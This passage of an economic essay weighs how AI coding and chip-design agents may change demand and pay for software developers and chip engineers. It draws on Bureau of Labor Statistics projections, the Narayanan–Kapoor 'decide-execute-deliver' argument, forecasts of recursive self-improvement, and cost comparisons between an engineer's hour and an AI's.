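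Such forecasts depend on companies building factories on schedule, which they often don't. In early 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio factory, originally planned for 2025, until at least 2030. That summer it was also cutting its core workforce to about 75,000 people, mainly because it had lost ground to competitors. The cuts put experienced chip engineers on the job market during a supposed shortage. Forecasts for design have a poor record too. In the 1990s the industry expected to need much larger design teams, but it never did.

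Indeed publishes a long data series on job advertisements for software developers, but there seems to be no equivalent for chip designers, so it is hard to check what managers say against how many people they hire.

### Will beginners start higher up?

AI is "almost certain" to eliminate many entry-level jobs in chip design, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Impact On Engineering Jobs May Be Different Than Expected*. Several of the people it interviewed expect graduates to start on more advanced work instead, because they will have learned the new tools at university. Kexun Zhang of ChipAgents, a start-up that sells design agents, thinks juniors no longer need to know the tools in detail before they can start learning how a whole project fits together.

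Nandan Nayampally of Baya Systems, which supplies chip designs, thinks mid-level engineers will have the hardest time. In his view, beginners are used to AI and senior engineers understand the whole system, while those in between may find AI a bit challenging. He may be right, but in software the job losses have so far fallen on beginners.

The optimistic argument that graduates can start higher up holds only if companies want inexperienced people in those positions, and an agent that does the routine work gives companies no new reason to want them. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys says that when customers see the productivity gains, they first ask whether they can reduce their workforce. Thiruvengadam would rather they used the gains to do more. Customers tell Siemens they want to hire experts in a field, such as wireless circuits, instead of experts in a tool. Daren McLearnon of Keysight,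 another toolmaker, asked where experienced engineers will come from if AI removes the entry-level jobs.

AI can also make training cheaper. Nvidia trained a language model on its own design documents and the RTL of every graphics chip it has designed, and junior designers can ask it how a circuit works instead of interrupting a senior colleague. Dally calls it "a very patient mentor". In the earlier example of a junior developer, a model that did all the seniors' teaching and checking for free would cut the firm's first-year loss from $150,000 to $110,000. That saving would not make up for the loss of the routine work that used to pay for training.

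Nearly everyone quoted here works for a company that sells design tools or chip designs, and none of them gives hiring figures. The closest to a causal estimate is Raymond and Dillon's GitHub Copilot study, in which junior hiring did not fall in design engineering. That result is imprecise, the category isn't limited to chips, and Copilot is mainly for writing software, so the study is weak evidence that junior chip designers' jobs are safer than junior software developers'. It can't show how agents such as ChipStack will affect demand for chip designers.

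### Why chips may not follow software

Mistakes cost far more in chip design than in software, which slows automation. Suppose an agent saves $2 million of design work but raises the chance of an additional production run by 5 percentage points. If that run costs $30 million for masks and $50 million in delayed sales, the added risk costs $4 million on average, more than the agent saves. If a software fault costs $100,000 to repair, the same added risk costs only $5,000. Chip companies will therefore keep people checking AI's work for longer than software companies will, and verification engineers should benefit most. Better verification agents would weaken this protection, because they could reduce both the risk of mistakes and the labour needed to catch them.

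Secrecy about designs also slows automation, especially at start-ups, which don't have decades of their own work to train models on, as Nvidia does. Agents can partly make up for scarce examples by running design tools and learning from the results, as Verkor's did, so this obstacle will probably shrink sooner than the cost of mistakes. Until then, AI may save more labour at the largest chip companies than at small ones.

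The small number of EDA suppliers could either raise or lower demand for chip designers. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most chip companies, so a good agent could spread quickly. But an agent still needs their simulators and layout programs, and they can raise the prices of those tools. If they keep most of the savings, chip companies have less reason to replace engineers, but design costs also fall less, so fewer new chips become worthwhile. However, Verkor used free tools for the layout of its first processor, and Krishna and colleagues argue that agents will make it easier to switch suppliers because engineers will no longer need to learn each supplier's tools.

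Software companies can sell as many copies as customers want, but chip companies need factory space. When factories are full, cheaper design can't increase total chip output, and a new chip has to take capacity from an old one. This limits the extra work that AI can create for designers. But full factories also make good design more valuable. Making a chip 10% smaller yields about 11% more chips from the same silicon, which is worth a great deal to a company that can sell every chip it gets. As long as AI companies are competing for capacity, many chip companies will probably use the time AI saves their designers to improve the next chip, as AMD did, before they consider letting designers go.

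## What do forecasters expect, and what if AI can do the whole job?

Official forecasters in the United States expect the country to have more software developers in 2035 than in 2025, though they have cut their growth forecast two years in a row. They assume technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. Some people who follow AI closely expect it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, including in everything developers and chip designers do. If that happens, growing demand for software will no longer protect engineers' jobs, and engineers will struggle to earn more than it costs to have AI do the same work.

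### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes new ten-year projections every year. The table combines the bureau's *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) and later releases. The last figure for hardware engineers is unofficial and comes from Arizona State University's careers site, which starts from about 79,900 jobs in 2025, while the bureau counts 76,100.

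| Period | Software developers | Computer hardware engineers | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | +7.2% | +4.0% |
| 2024–34 | +15.8% | +7% | +3.1% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | +9.4% (unofficial) | +3.5% |

In its 2023–33 projections, the bureau expected 1,995,700 software developers in 2033. It now expects 1,892,600 in 2035, about 103,000 fewer despite the extra two years. The new projection implies growth of 10% over a decade, or about 1% a year, the same pace that Crane and Soto found for coders since ChatGPT's release. The bureau is in effect projecting that the recent slowdown will continue for another ten years.

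The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together. About 18,500 of these are new jobs, and the other 87,600 replace people who change occupation, retire or stop working for other reasons. If employers left about one in five of those replacement openings unfilled, the number of jobs wouldn't grow. Firms that use AI have so far cut back mainly by hiring less, so the replacement openings are the part of the projection most likely to be wrong.

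The outlook for people who design hardware hasn't clearly worsened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical and Electronics Engineers* projects 10% growth for electrical engineers, up from 9.1% two years earlier, and 4% for electronics engineers, down from 9.1%. The bureau also projects 7% growth for computer hardware engineers, which it attributes to the processors in household appliances, medical devices and cars, without mentioning AI chips. Because the occupation is small, that is only 5,600 jobs over ten years. The bureau's count of these engineers fell from 84,100 in 2023 to 76,100 in 2025, so the count can change between surveys by more than the growth projected for a decade.

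### How the bureau makes its projections

The bureau first projects the size of the labour force and the economy, then employment in about 300 industries, and finally employment in about 800 occupations within them. Computer systems design, the contractors' industry, has about 2.4 million jobs, of which about 500,000, or nearly 21%, are for software developers. If the bureau expected the industry to grow 15% and developers to keep their share, it would project 15% more developers there. If it expected AI to lower their share to 20%, it would project only about 10% more, so a change of less than one percentage point in the assumed share would remove about a third of the projected growth.

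Bureau of Labor Statistics analysts adjust employment projections for AI only when they find the evidence convincing, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. They interview experts and read research on language models, image generators and agents. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the approach with case studies that use information available in June 2024, before coding agents had spread.

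The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so they count anyone who loses work in one occupation as working in another and can't show mass unemployment. The bureau also assumes that productivity will grow in line with history. If AI sped up productivity growth equally in all industries, the bureau's method would project a bigger economy with the same number of jobs. If AI sped it up more in some industries than in others, jobs would move between them, but the bureau has no data on how much and considers any guess highly speculative.

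The bureau therefore describes its figures as a scenario based on its assumptions, and warns that they probably won't hold if technology advances much faster than before. In software, that may already be happening. If developers at companies that use agents heavily produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as they did four years ago, their output has grown 11% to 19% a year. Bessen's figure for all developers between 2003 and 2022 was 3.9% a year. The 10% projection is best read as what would happen if AI affected employment the way earlier tools did.

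### The argument that people will still decide and answer for the result

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software engineers to hold up, and perhaps to grow, because AI takes over only the middle of the job. They call software work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". When the bank wants to let customers freeze a lost card, somebody first decides what should happen to a payment already under way. Somebody then executes that decision by writing the code. Finally, somebody delivers the feature by testing it, connecting it to the bank's other systems and taking responsibility if customers lose money. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings, which takes people a lot of time to build.

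Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't change this. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision well, every competitor can use it to do so, and making that decision well is no longer an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complex. Liability laws and industry regulations also already make people responsible for what they release, and societies can strengthen those rules. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose job is to control the machine that does the lifting.

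Their main evidence is the large gap between growth in code and growth in software releases. They also cite a dataset of recorded coding-agent sessions, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. Code that people accepted without supervising the agent introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human code. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

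The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) supports the argument with a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers. They spent about 15% of a typical day reading or writing code, 14% debugging, 8% running tests and 2% on documentation. Even if AI did all four activities instantly, each developer could produce at most 64% more. Chip design seems to fit the sandwich even better, because verification takes most of a project's engineering hours.

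The argument has three weaknesses, though. First, it rests partly on today's AI being too unreliable to release code without human checks, a limit that better models could remove. Second, agents already draft requirements and test their own work. Third, the claim that people will move on to harder decisions assumes that they will remain better than AI at making them. If AI became better than a bank's managers at judging which features customers want, a bank that left those decisions to people would lose customers to one that used AI.

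Even if people stay responsible for the work, far fewer of them may be needed. If one engineer can supervise agents that do the work of ten, demand for software must grow tenfold to keep all ten engineers employed. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand could grow that much, since people are already making small programs that nobody would have paid for before. They see no ceiling on demand for code, unlike demand for food, which is limited by how much people can eat. But demand for cotton cloth had no obvious ceiling in 1850 either, and producers eventually reached one.

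Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. This supports their view less than it first seems to, because other occupations, such as telegraph operator, disappeared when a new technology removed the need for the work. They see the same thing happening at Chegg, which sold homework help, and at Stack Overflow, where programmers asked questions that they now put to AI. Some software could also become unnecessary. A small firm that can ask an agent to do its accounts may not need an accounting program, or the developers who maintain it.

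### The argument that AI will soon do everything

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks automated research would then speed up progress enough for AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, or even in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away.

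Patel starts from AI's rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, keep what works and learn from it. Much of AI research and software development can be checked in a similar way, since researchers can measure whether a new method improves a model and tests can check code. Decisions such as whether a bank should let customers unfreeze each other's cards are harder to test, so this kind of progress threatens the middle of the sandwich more directly than its ends.

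In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. A new developer at a bank, for example, spends months learning which systems are fragile and whom to ask about them. A model can use that knowledge only if somebody writes it down or gives the model access to the records.

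In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted, the two guests disagree about how likely an "intelligence explosion" is before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, puts the chance at more than 50% and expects such AI in 2027. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, puts the chance at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

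Even if full automation arrives on Erdil's date of 2040, a developer who is 22 in 2026 will be only 36. Full automation presumably includes physical work such as plumbing, which needs capable robots, while software development needs only a computer. Developers could therefore lose their last tasks well before 2040 even if Erdil is right. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. The results will show fairly soon whether his slower forecast is still too cautious.

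### How these views fit the record

In recent years, most forecasters have expected too little of AI. Patel, for example, cut a forecast from most of a decade to a few years within three months. In chip design, a newer agent reportedly handles designs far longer than those earlier models failed on. This record is a reason to expect AI's abilities sooner than forecast. It counts against 2040 as a median date for AI that can do a developer's job, and against the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that relies on AI staying unreliable. But Patel has already adjusted to the record, and people who have just been surprised often overcorrect, so 2027 deserves more doubt than 2030.

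People have wrongly predicted the end of programming since the 1950s, often after correctly judging what the new tools could do. Most of the prominent software layoffs that companies or reporters linked to AI in 2026 probably had other causes. The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that jobs will hold up well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast too few programmers for 1980 and far too many for 2018.

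AI will therefore probably be able to do most of a developer's tasks sooner than official forecasters assume, but employers will probably take longer to respond than people like Patel expect. Software companies are still likely to move much faster than drafters' employers did, because developers have adopted AI agents so quickly.

### When no task is left

Until now, demand for software could protect jobs because every additional program needed some human work. That protection ends once no task is left for people to do. Suppose that labour is the only cost, that the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and that AI does work for 5% of what a person would cost. The table shows what happens as people's share of the work falls.

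| Share of the work that people do | Price (old price = 1) | Purchases (old level = 1) | Jobs (old level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 2.6 | 131 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 8.5 | 170 |
| 2% | 0.07 | 55 | 110 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 78 | 39 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 89 | 0 |

Automation creates jobs until people do only about a tenth of the work, because each step makes software much cheaper and customers buy much more of it. After that, the price can hardly fall further, since most of what remains is the cost of AI. Purchases then grow more slowly than people's share of the work shrinks, so jobs disappear. When AI does all the work, customers buy 89 times as much software as before and nobody has a job making it.

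The example is favorable to developers because it assumes that demand stays elastic even after the price has fallen by 95%. Bessen's estimates suggest that demand for cloth, steel and cars did not stay elastic. But the example still shows that employment and pay could keep growing until shortly before the end, as the reader who commented on Imas's essay also suspected. A healthy job market in 2026 or 2028 is therefore weak evidence about the final stage.

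As long as AI and a developer do different parts of the work, AI makes the developer's part more valuable. Once AI can do every part equally well, employers have no reason to pay a developer more than AI would cost for the same result.

### An engineer's hour and an AI's hour

The median American software developer earns about $65 an hour, based on a 2,080-hour year. If benefits, equipment and office space add 40%, which is a rough assumption, the employer pays about $92 an hour.

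GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent software gives a rough idea of what AI costs. The AI bill was about $120,000. If the job would once have needed eight people for 18 months, AI replaced about 25,000 hours of human work at about $4.80 an hour, compared with $92 an hour for an engineer.

GitHub still needed the engineer to supervise for three and a half months, which is about 600 hours and costs $55,000. That raises the total to about $175,000, or $7 for each hour replaced. The engineer supplied about 2% of the hours the project would once have taken but accounted for almost a third of its cost. This calculation leaves out the colleagues who helped.

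If AI could have done the whole job, GitHub would have had no reason to pay a person more than about $5 an hour for it, which is less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Developers wouldn't accept that, so they would move to work that AI couldn't do, if there was any. Their pay would then depend on wages in those other occupations, where many other displaced workers might also be looking for jobs.

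Rewrites suit AI unusually well, so $4.80 is near the low end. If a harder project needed 20 times as much computing per hour of human work because the agent tried many approaches that failed, AI would cost $96 an hour, slightly more than the engineer. But if computing costs then halved every year, AI would cost $6 an hour after four years. High computing costs may therefore not protect engineers' jobs for long.

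### What could still keep people employed

Some jobs could survive because the law or customers require a person to take responsibility for the work. Electrical engineers with a state licence, for example, can oversee other engineers' work and sign off on projects, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Software has no widely used equivalent, but governments could create one for systems that run banks, hospitals or power grids.

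The number of jobs this would protect depends on how well the responsible person has to understand each system. Suppose a bank has 200 software systems, and an engineer can understand five well enough to answer for them. The bank needs 40 engineers. If software becomes so cheap that the bank runs 600 systems, it needs 120, so elastic demand would protect jobs again. But if engineers only have to sign for a system without understanding it, one engineer could sign for hundreds, and companies would be paying them mostly to take the blame. Firms in countries with looser rules could also undercut those that pay for real supervision.

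Customers' preference for dealing with people will probably protect few developers' jobs. Patients may want a human nurse, and audiences may want human musicians, but a bank's customers don't know who wrote its app and have little reason to care. The preference may matter more when a developer sits with a client to work out what they need, though even there clients may come to prefer an agent that is available at any hour.

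Scarce computing power could protect more people, at least for a while. The price of AI depends on what else its computing could be used for, as well as on what it costs to run. Suppose a drug company looking for new medicines would pay $60 for the computing that replaces an hour of a developer's work. A bank that wants to use AI instead of a developer has to pay $60 as well, so a developer who accepts $50 gets the job, even if AI is better at it. People can then earn good wages doing things AI does well, because the computing is being used for something more valuable.

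How long this lasts depends on how quickly companies add computing power and how many valuable uses they find for it. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the computing power coming into use this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If computing power grows faster than its valuable uses, the bank's $60 falls towards the cost of running the chips, and the developer's pay falls with it.

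### Cheaper software for the rest of the economy

Cheaper software benefits everyone who uses it, but the direct saving is smaller than the attention to AI coding suggests. US employers spend about $330 billion a year on software developers, or about 1% of the economy, assuming every developer earns the median salary and overheads add 40%. If AI did all their work for 5% of the cost and companies wanted no additional software, the saving would be a one-time gain of about 1% of output.

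The benefit grows if companies buy more as prices fall. With a price elasticity of 0.5, the total gain to buyers would be about 1.7% of the economy. If the elasticity stayed at 1.5 as prices fell, the gain would be about 7.5%, or an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year over ten years. Demand for most products becomes less elastic as they get cheaper, so the lower end is more likely. These figures leave out the value of software that speeds up scientific research, which could be the largest benefit but is much harder to estimate.

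So far, AI has added to economic growth mainly through construction. Dylan Patel says most American growth at the end of 2025 came from building AI infrastructure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects this building to keep creating jobs outside software. It projects 120,400 more jobs by 2035 in data processing, web hosting and similar services, a 25% rise, and 58,800 more at utilities, partly because data centres need a lot of electricity. It also projects 34.6% more data scientists.

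Office and administrative support, where AI and other software take over routine tasks, would lose 752,100 jobs over the same period. That is more than four times the number the bureau expects software developers to gain. Cheaper software could therefore eliminate far more clerical jobs than software development jobs, even if AI advances only at the historical pace.

### How chips and AI research could speed each other up

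Engineers affect the pace of AI out of proportion to their number, because AI is software that runs on chips. Better models help companies design better chips, which let them train better models. AI can also find better training methods without new chips. Patel argues that this is already happening, citing an assessment of Anthropic that METR published after working inside the company for three months.

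AI researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so the size of the effect depends largely on how easily additional thinking can replace these experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on research work and on computing for experiments, and AI multiplies the research work by 100 while computing stays the same. If thinking can replace experiments fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1), progress becomes 10 times as fast. If it can't (an elasticity of 0.5), progress becomes only about twice as fast. The first case looks like the explosion that Kokotajlo expects, and the second is closer to a very good decade for research. Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Kwa's estimate that AI had raised Anthropic researchers' output about 2.5 times doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't measure how fast the models improve.

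The chip side of the cycle is slower. A leading-edge chip takes about two years to design, and manufacturing and testing the first ones might add six months. If agents cut the design time to four and a half months, as the start-up Verkor predicts, a new generation could arrive every ten or eleven months instead of every 30. But if AI made each yearly generation 14% better than it would otherwise have been, matching the best result from OpenAI's work with AMD, the additional gains would take more than five years to compound to a doubling.

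Faster design also doesn't make factories produce more chips, and new factories, power stations and grid connections all take years to build. AI could eventually speed up their construction, but that depends more on robots, permits and construction crews than on code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects rising electricity demand, largely from AI, to drive much of the growth in four of the ten fastest-growing industries. A data centre short of power gains almost as much from a chip design that does 14% more computing with the same electricity as from 14% more electricity. Companies will keep paying well for such designs, whether people or AI produce them.
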